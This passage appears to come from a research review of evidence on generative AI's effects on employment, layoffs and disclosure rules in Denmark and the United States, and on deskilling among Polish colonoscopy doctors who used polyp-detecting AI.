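Economists had the same argument about computers in the 1990s. Alan Krueger reported in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned more than those who didn't, which looked like a reward for computer skills. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium for people who used pencils. Hardly anyone believes that pencils raise wages. It is more likely that well-paid jobs tend to involve pencils, and that employers gave computers to people who were already well paid. The pencil result showed that comparing users with non-users was a poor way to measure the effect of computers on wages, though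 it didn't prove that there was no effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard can check whether the premiums predate chatbots, because they have the same people's pay from before ChatGPT. Both premiums already existed in November 2022, before these workers used chatbots, and neither has grown noticeably since.

### What the confidence interval excludes

Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that the effects of chatbot use on earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero. Their confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The limit was 1% in the 2025 version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

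Even the 2% figure depends on a modelling choice. Adopters' pay was growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT, so the regression includes a separate time trend for adopters. That trend also absorbs part of any effect that builds up gradually. This happens with changes of occupation, where the model with the trend gives an effect of 1.3% for 2024, while the month-by-month estimates without it reach about 4% by December. For earnings, 3% is the safer figure to use, because the month-by-month estimates rule out only changes larger than that.

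Whether 3% is a tight limit depends on how large an effect it was reasonable to expect. The 2025 version reported that chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average. If employers had passed all of this on as higher pay, the rise would have been at the edge of what the data can exclude. If they had passed on a third, the study could not have distinguished the resulting 1% rise from zero. The result is therefore evidence against large gains or losses in pay, but little evidence about small ones. Users who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in pay either. That is more surprising, since an hour is over a tenth of a working day, though they may have overestimated the saving.

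This comparison would miss some effects at any sample size. Everyone in the 2024 survey worked in one of the 11 occupations that June, so the comparison of workers leaves out anyone AI had already pushed into other work or unemployment. It would also miss any effect that users and non-users shared. Some spillovers to non-users clearly exist, since 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly dealing with pupils' use of it. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers on pay and hours were small, partly on the grounds that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark remained stable at about 20%. In addition, 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, although people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have earned.

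Of the outcomes in the registers, only changes of occupation were associated with chatbot use. Adopters were more likely than non-adopters to have switched occupation since November 2022, and the earnings of adopters who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs. But people may also use chatbots because they are new to a job, and people often change occupation for better pay. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing adopters who switched with non-adopters who switched, rather than with everyone in work.

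### Danish workplaces and their youngest staff

The registers also cover people who have left their jobs, so the comparison of workplaces doesn't miss them. Total hours did not detectably change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots compared with those that didn't, and the confidence interval excludes effects larger than 2%. People who already worked there before ChatGPT kept the same hours on average, whether or not they stayed.

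However, AI use differed less between the two kinds of workplace than the labels suggest. Where the employer did nothing, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer only encouraged use, the figures were 76% and 18%. Encouragement therefore goes with about 11 extra daily users per 100 workers. The study could miss a 2% fall in employment, which would be two jobs per 100 workers, or about one for every six extra daily users.

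As in the payroll study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in several of the exposed Danish occupations, but their share of staff fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. The confidence interval excludes a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Humlum and Vestergaard multiply this limit by 43%, the share of workplaces that encourage chatbots, and calculate that adoption could have contributed at most 0.14 points to a total decline of about 0.6 points. They call this a small fraction, though it is nearly a quarter. They also assume that AI had no effect at the other 57% of workplaces, where many people used it and where managers may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them.

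### American firms that advertise for AI staff

Researchers in the United States have mostly had to infer AI adoption from firms' public actions. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) searched almost 200 million job adverts for "GenAI integrator" roles, which involve building generative AI into a firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert by March 2025. About 10,400 of 281,000 firms had, and these firms accounted for 16% of the jobs in the data. They used LinkedIn profiles to count the junior and senior people each firm employed.

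From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and those that didn't. According to the May 2026 revision, it then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms over six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from slower hiring. Juniors at adopters also became less likely to leave, as in the payroll study.

The timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that AI took over junior work at these firms. The decline starts in the first quarter of 2023, when few of them had posted an integrator advert, because a firm that first advertised in 2025 also counts as an adopter in 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior recruitment early because they expected AI to do the work soon, but say they can't test this directly with their data. When they line firms up by the date of their first advert, junior employment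 begins to fall about two quarters after the advert and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This fits an effect of AI much better, as long as firms post the advert around the time they start using AI.

The comparison of occupations also has two possible explanations. Between 2018 and late 2022, the growth of junior employment in highly exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs was about 14 log points higher at adopters than at other firms. By early 2025, half of that relative gain had disappeared. AI may have caused the decline, or a hiring boom may have ended. The equivalent figure for senior staff kept rising, so the end of a boom could explain the pattern only if it affected juniors much more.

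### Did the labour market cause the adoption?

Reverse causation could produce a result like this. A firm that can't find enough junior workers may buy AI to do their work. A firm with falling sales may adopt AI to save money, and would have hired fewer people anyway. The bias can also go the other way, because growing firms have more money to experiment with AI, which makes AI appear to increase employment.

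Job adverts are evidence against the first possibility, because a firm short of juniors should keep advertising for them, and Hosseini and Lichtinger find that adopters posted fewer junior adverts as their junior employment fell. Weak sales would also reduce adverts, so this doesn't rule out the second possibility. To test that, they compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter. Like the firm controls in the payroll study, this comparison removes the effect of a general downturn at a firm, but not the effect of a decision to save money on juniors while protecting experienced staff. They also find no sign that junior employment at adopters was especially sensitive to interest rates.

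Another study shows how badly selection can mislead in this setting. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) used licence records for GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that helps programmers write code, at 5,414 large firms. The firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in the 2021 technology boom. When Raymond and Dillon simply compared them with the other firms before and after ChatGPT's release, technical hiring fell by 10.1% while the number of technical staff rose by 6.7%. An analyst could use the first figure to argue that AI destroys jobs, or the second to argue that it creates them. Both figures mostly reflect the boom, because hiring at these firms had further to fall and the people they had already hired stayed.

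Raymond and Dillon's solution uses the dates when firms review their software contracts. A large firm needs its lawyers, security staff and buyers to approve new software. All the firms already used GitHub to store and manage their code, and each had a scheduled date to review that contract. GitHub had recorded these dates by December 2022, a month before Copilot went on sale to businesses. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to how either was doing. Reviews sped up purchases. A year later, reviewed firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for their review.

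Monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower a year after a review. Only about a fifth of firms had bought Copilot because of the review, so if Copilot caused the whole drop, hiring at those firms must have fallen much more. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it fell by 29%, to about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. Firms posted fewer job adverts, but the adverts did not stay up longer, so a labour shortage is an unlikely explanation.

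The review dates were fixed in 2022, so a shortage or weak sales in 2023 cannot have influenced them. This makes the study the best evidence here that adopting AI reduces junior hiring. The method still assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. Two results support that assumption: reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon, but a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help promote it. The main limit is that the 29% applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easy to do so, and covers only one type of software up to mid-2025.

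AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for the slump in technical hiring. At firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the overall drop since 2022.

### A smaller junior share without fewer juniors

A firm with 40 juniors and 60 seniors can reduce its junior share from 40% to 37.5% by losing four juniors or by adding about seven seniors. Only the loss of juniors reduces the number of jobs for beginners.

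*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found something close to the second case. It used 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and inferred adoption from adverts that involve generative AI. Foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI reduced their share of junior workers relative to comparable affiliates of other companies, mainly because they employed more senior workers. Total employment may have grown modestly. Chandar also co-wrote the payroll study, so this milder result doesn't come from a critic of that study.

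Focusing on foreign affiliates should reduce reverse causation, since a shortage of junior workers in Lisbon is unlikely to determine whether a head office in Chicago adopts AI. But a problem affecting the whole company could still influence both AI adoption and hiring abroad.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink use a model to separate two reasons why demand for a type of worker might change. If AI makes the whole firm more productive, the firm may expand and want more of everyone. AI also changes which tasks are left for each type of worker, and this can help one type while hurting another. In simplified form, with changes in logs,

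$$\Delta \ln L_k = p + t_k$$

where $L_k$ is the firm's demand for workers of type $k$, $p$ is the productivity effect that all types share, and $t_k$ is the effect of changes in that type's tasks.

Suppose junior employment stays flat and senior employment rises by 6%. If productivity gains raised employment in both groups by 3%, the change in tasks must have reduced junior employment by 3% and raised senior employment by 3%. Growth would then have offset a real loss of junior work. If productivity gains had no effect, the change in tasks left junior employment unchanged and raised senior employment by 6%. Both versions fit the employment figures equally well, so the split between the two effects depends on what else goes into the model. Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe their own evidence of productivity gains as suggestive, so the split is uncertain.

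If growth offsets losses, as Hampole and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, that would explain why studies of total employment find so little effect. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) finds no drop in total US job adverts at firms or in industries that use more AI, though it doesn't rule out losses in particular occupations. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed executives for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

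### Why Denmark and the United States might differ

| Study | What counts as adopting AI | Junior or young staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers say their employer encourages chatbots | No change in share aged 22–25, to within a third of a point | No change in total hours, to within 2% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | An advert for someone to build AI into the firm's work | Employment about 9% lower after six quarters | Senior employment still growing |
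| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licences | Hiring of junior software engineers about 40% lower | No change in hiring of experienced software engineers |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Adverts that involve generative AI | Lower share of staff | Senior employment higher |

Humlum and Vestergaard note that hiring and firing cost little in Denmark, as in the United States, so strict labour law is not an obvious explanation for the Danish results. They also note that workers in the two countries have taken up AI at similar rates.

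The difference is also too large for statistical noise alone to explain. People aged 22 to 25 make up about 8% of staff in the Danish data. If their employment had fallen by 9% at adopting workplaces, as junior employment did in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, their share would have dropped by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest drop within the Danish confidence interval. But Hosseini and Lichtinger define juniors by job level, not age, and their juniors make up 41% of the workforce at adopting firms, so many must be over 25.

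The definition of adoption probably matters more. A Danish employer can encourage chatbot use with one email, while an American firm that recruits someone to build AI into its work has usually decided to change how the work is done. Raymond and Dillon's firms went further and generally bought licences for most of their technical staff. An email and a reorganisation are unlikely to have the same effect on hiring.

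The Danish averages could also obscure a large effect in a few jobs. Raymond and Dillon found a big drop in hiring but no change in total technical staff after a year, because a year's recruits are few compared with the people already there. The Danish study examines hiring, but the interval around its estimate includes changes of up to 0.5% of employment a month. At a workplace that normally recruits 2% of its staff each month, hiring could fall by a quarter without the study detecting it. The effect in Raymond and Dillon's data is concentrated in junior coding jobs, and software developers are only one of the 11 occupations in the Danish study. Its estimates for single occupations are much less precise than its pooled ones.

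Timing may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before much of the recent improvement in AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger's 9% had already appeared by mid-2024, so if both studies are right, the kind of adoption and the kind of job must explain much of the difference. Researchers could test this with the Danish registers, which still record who hires whom. They could follow the recruitment of junior developers through 2025 and 2026, and compare employers that rebuilt their work around AI with those that only allowed it.

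## Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Few researchers can link payroll records to data on AI adoption. Asking employers why they are cutting jobs, or workers why they lost theirs, is much quicker. Most headline figures on AI layoffs come from such answers, which vary widely depending on who asks.

### Challenger's monthly count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. In November 2026 employers blamed AI for 20,992 of 75,321 announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the year's total of cuts blamed on AI to 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160% more than at the same point in 2025.

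The table divides the year into periods, using Challenger's running totals as reported by Prokerala's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026), CME Group (2026) and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

| 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
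| August and September | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large announcements can cause swings like August's drop and November's rise in layoffs blamed on AI, without a matching change in how useful AI is to employers. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. According to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. The plan probably accounts for much of both figures. If so, some of November's AI layoffs may be spread over the next four years or never happen. CME Group warns that Challenger's count does not separate imminent layoffs from later ones.

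Challenger also appears to assign each cut to a single reason, since its totals for AI and economic conditions add up without overlap. If so, a company that gives several reasons adds either all of its cuts to the AI total or none.

AI's share of announced job cuts has risen partly because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, and government employers account for more than half of that drop. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would be 12% instead of 21%. But the number of cuts blamed on AI has also more than doubled.

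Announced cuts are also a small part of all layoffs. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Fortune (2025) that federal data showed about 1.7 million layoffs over a period in which Challenger counted 71,321 cuts, about 4% as many. If layoffs continued at the same pace, the cuts blamed on AI in November 2026 equaled a little over 1% of all layoffs.

### AI washing

A company with falling sales has an incentive to blame AI for its layoffs. Investors may see cuts caused by weak demand as a sign of trouble, but see the same cuts as good management if the company presents them as modernisation. Critics call it "AI washing" when a firm passes off ordinary cost cutting as a result of AI. A firm can do this without lying outright, because most large companies have some AI project they can mention.

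AI washing is hard to prove in a single case, since outsiders rarely see how a firm made its decision. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that the data don't show AI replacing workers in large numbers. This is evidence against the more dramatic claims about AI, but it doesn't show that firms are misreporting their reasons. The cuts blamed on AI are such a small part of all layoffs that national data might look much the same even if AI had caused all of those cuts.

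Employers may also sincerely expect more from AI than it delivers. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of people surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but only 14% of those surveyed a year later reported that it had. Even so, 39% expected reductions over the following year. Challenger counts planned layoffs, so its figures could overstate AI's effect even if every company were honest.

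### New York's checkbox

Employers in New York State must usually give the authorities 90 days' notice of a large layoff. Since March 2025 the notice has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026).

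Nationally, employers blamed AI for 4.7% of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025. At the same rate, seven or eight of these 160 companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because a few big companies can account for much of the national figure, but the box covers every kind of automation, which should make ticks more common. None of the 160 companies ticked it, which suggests that at least some employers are under-reporting.

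Employers have reasons to leave the box blank. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that there is "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI (republished in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). A written admission to a regulator could also be awkward in a later dispute with a union or a former employee. When New York's governor proposed the question, the employment law firm Littler noted that the proposal didn't explain how employers should present the information or how the state would use it. An employer gains nothing by ticking the box, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it.

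A company could therefore tell investors that AI led to layoffs and leave the box empty without contradicting itself. Its executives may believe that AI lets the company manage with fewer people, even though no particular tool took over the work of any of the workers it laid off.

Many layoffs are never reported on the form because they are too small to require notice. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), a mass layoff generally requires notice if it affects at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at a site. An office of 600 could dismiss 150 people without meeting either threshold. Zhao also sees companies moving from large one-off layoffs to smaller, rolling ones, which are more likely to stay below the thresholds.

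Three states now require some disclosure of AI's part in layoffs, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). California's governor signed its version on 30 September 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that employers there must give extra information when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but the size thresholds and penalties stay the same.

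New York's legislature has gone further and passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August 2026 (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

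### The federal bill and the jobs nobody advertises

Even a complete record of layoffs would miss much of AI's possible effect on employment, because employment among young workers in exposed jobs has weakened mainly through reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

A bill in Congress would fill part of this gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in November 2025. It has not become law, and PolicySoup's legislation tracker (2025) lists it as still in committee.

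The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many vacated posts they had decided not to fill because AI could do the work. The department would decide which private companies must also report. It would publish the results each quarter and an analysis of the net effect every six months.

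This would record much more than New York's checkbox, as the table shows for a listed company that openly names AI as the cause.

| What the company does | Challenger's count | New York notice | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 300 layoffs at one site in New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dismisses ten people without an announcement | No | No | Yes |
| Decides straight away not to replace someone who leaves | No | No | Yes |
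| Never creates the graduate jobs it would have offered without AI | No | No | No |

The wording on unfilled posts also leaves a loophole, because a company has to report a post only if someone occupied it during the previous quarter. If an employee leaves in February and the company decides in August not to hire a replacement, the post was empty throughout the previous quarter, April to June, so the company doesn't have to report it. A company that keeps postponing the decision also has nothing to report.

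### What workers say

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Roughly 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported losing a job to AI.

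For a simple random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around 3% is

$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1250}} \approx 0.03 \pm 0.009$$

or about 2% to 4%. The true uncertainty is larger, because YouGov draws on people who have chosen to join its online panel. Careless answers also matter when so few people say yes. The 3% represents about 38 people, and if one in a hundred of all respondents had clicked "yes" by mistake, they would make up about a third of that group. Another 3 to 4% weren't sure, roughly as many as said yes.

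*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) calculates that three per cent would be about 4.9 million workers, 23 times the 214,218 cuts that Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023. Both figures could be right if AI caused the same share of unannounced layoffs as of announced ones, but that seems unlikely because many unannounced layoffs are in restaurants and on building sites.

Everyone in the sample was working when they answered, so the survey left out the people AI may have hurt most. Including unemployed people would probably change the 3% only modestly. Dixon gives the unemployment rate at the time as 4.1%. Even if a fifth of unemployed people had lost a job to AI, the 3% would rise only to about 3.7%. The survey also left out people who had given up looking for work, and their number is harder to estimate.

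A bigger problem is that workers rarely know why their employer let them go. An employee may lose their job months after their employer introduces a chatbot, but they don't see the sales forecasts or the board's headcount target. They mostly have to rely on the employer's explanation, and employers have incentives to exaggerate or conceal AI's role.

Other surveys show how much the wording matters. In a Gallup survey from February 2026, reported by 4 Corner Resources (2026), only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason when they answered in their own words. SmarterArticles cites a commercial poll of 1,000 laid-off workers in which 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. These results don't contradict each other, because AI can contribute to a layoff without being the main reason. But neither workers' suspicions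 nor employers' explanations show whether the layoffs would have happened without AI.

The same goes for promotions. The gap between 9% and 3% is too large to be sampling error, but people may like to credit a promotion to their own AI skills, and some of them would have been promoted anyway.

### What a disclosure rule would need

To be informative, a disclosure rule would have to define when a layoff counts as caused by AI. The most natural test is whether the employer would have kept the job if the AI system had been unavailable. The federal bill does not define "substantially due", so two companies could report the same decision differently. It does limit AI layoffs to cases where AI replaces or automates a person's work, which seems to exclude layoffs made to pay for data centres. It is less clear whether the bill covers a company that cuts jobs now because it expects AI to do the work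 next year.

The rule would also need to cover planned recruitment, because an employer could otherwise halve its graduate intake and truthfully report no AI layoffs. One way to do this is to compare each year's entry-level vacancies with those from before the company adopted AI.

Someone would then have to check the answers. An employer that blames AI could name the system, give the date it came into use and list the tasks it took over. Inspectors could check whether the company later refilled the post or gave the work to a contractor. They would also have to examine a sample of the companies that reported no effect, since New York's experience suggests that companies can mislead more easily by leaving AI's role unreported. The federal bill contains no penalties and no procedure for checking reports. It also requires the department to publish the underlying data and explicitly provides confidentiality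 only to private companies, so listed companies would still have to worry about how investors and the press might react.

Even honest, well-checked reports would miss some effects. A translation agency that loses customers to a chatbot may lay off staff and correctly give falling sales as the reason, without knowing where the customers went. It would therefore be more useful to require large employers to supply the linked records of AI use and hiring that Meng and Chen call for. Employers know when they adopted AI and whom they hired, and they wouldn't have to judge whether one caused the other.

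## Polish doctors' detection rates after AI was introduced

Employment records can't show whether people who keep their jobs lose skills because AI does part of the work. This loss, known as deskilling, is hard to detect because people's performance without help is rarely measured. Colonoscopy is an exception. In this procedure, a specialist doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Many hospitals track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

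The AI used in colonoscopy marks anything in the camera's picture that looks like a polyp, the broader class of growths that includes adenomas. It is not general-purpose. A chatbot can take over much more of a person's work, so its effects on skill may differ. But evidence on working professionals is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

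### A fall of six percentage points

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in November and December 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Because the centres were taking part in the ACCEPT trial, their AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. This let the researchers compare examinations from the three months or so before AI was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with AI available, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

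Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is a relative fall of 21%:

$$\frac{28.4 - 22.4}{28.4} \approx 0.21$$

Summaries often confuse the percentage-point fall with the relative fall. Medical Brief's *Doctors' performance dips when not using AI to ID colon cancer* reports a "6% drop in tumour detection rates", but a 6% drop would have left the rate at 26.7%. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also write that performance "fell by 6·0%", in a letter to the journal that published the study. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, correctly gives the relative fall as roughly 20%, but many readers will take "tumor" in the headline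 to mean cancer. The doctors found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and eight afterwards, which is too few to compare.

The study counted the adenomas that doctors found, not the ones they missed, so a lower detection rate could mean that the doctors overlooked more adenomas or that their patients had fewer. To count missed adenomas, someone would have to examine the same patients again.

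### Lost skill or less attention

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI come to rely on it and are less focused and motivated when it is off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, think this means doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. In an experiment on mammograms, readers detected less when they expected AI support. These results make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that the habit persists when a doctor knows the AI is off, because the people studied either had AI's help or expected it.

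Van de Sande and colleagues propose a more benign process, skill reallocation, in which doctors practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The researchers consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The computer scientist Catherine Menon pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a cyber-attack could make the AI unavailable.

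Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asked in the same collection whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits. A doctor who pays less attention on AI-free days could recover as soon as the AI is permanently removed, while one who has lost the ability to search might need retraining. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", which fits either explanation.

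### What else changed that winter

The study has no comparison group of centres without AI. It uses the period before AI to estimate what would have happened without it, so the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time are counted as effects of AI. One large change came on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI.

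Osmani suggested that this extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so some of the increase replaced screening work that it left out. Each centre also contributed between 197 and 201 examinations before AI, and complete counts would be very unlikely to match so closely. If the researchers stopped at about 200 per centre, the increase would be weak evidence of a heavier workload, though the paper mentions no such limit.

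Evidence from Montreal also counts somewhat against fatigue. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients of the day and 40.9% of later ones. This doesn't rule out an effect from a busy winter. The most useful check would be withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

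Differences between the patients are a more serious concern. Those examined without AI after its introduction were slightly younger than those examined before it, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so the first change would lower the detection rate and the second would raise it. Adjusting for both barely altered the result. Age alone could not have caused the fall. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points.

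Detection rates also depend on the reason for the examination. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of those with symptoms. In the Polish data, the reason was unknown for 35% of patients before AI was introduced and 40% after. People from the waiting list may have had a lower risk than earlier patients in ways that the Polish records don't show.

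The date determined whether doctors used AI, so they could not choose which patients to examine without it. Patients on AI days and AI-free days should therefore have been similar, which makes the AI-day results a useful comparison. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points, so something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day.

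The three detection rates fit two explanations equally well. Doctors may have lost skill and searched less carefully, with AI making up only half of the loss. Alternatively, the doctors may have lost no skill, but the new patients had fewer adenomas. The doctors would then have found adenomas in 22.4% of patients without AI, and AI would have added about three points.

### Four centres and five doctors

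Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. These figures come from the counts in the paper.

| Centre | Before AI | After, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues note that the larger falls at centres 1 and 3 could reflect regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to drop afterwards. This could explain why rates fell most at these two centres, but not why none of the four centres had a rise.

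The confidence interval also depends on the number of centres, because AI was introduced centre by centre and other changes at a centre would have affected many of its patients at once. Treating each centre as one observation gives an average fall of 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14 points to a rise of almost 2. About two-thirds of the overall fall comes from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily produce.

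*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, reports the criticism that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in two other measures. This objection is weaker than it looks because the estimates for those measures are imprecise. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a relative fall of 20%, which is almost the same as for the main measure but less precisely estimated. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. The confidence interval is consistent with a rise or fall of roughly half, so the study could have missed a substantial decline.

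### Results from Norway and Japan

In their reply to the letters in December 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials with proper control conditions to test whether the effect is real. Mori also co-wrote *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Norwegian trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI.

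The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them improved and three got worse between the first and last phases. The seven less experienced doctors, who were still learning, had no significant decline either.

The Norwegian result is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were mainly overlooking small adenomas, which would fit the stable number of advanced ones, the Norwegian measure could miss the same problem. Since the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, they may never have come to depend on it.

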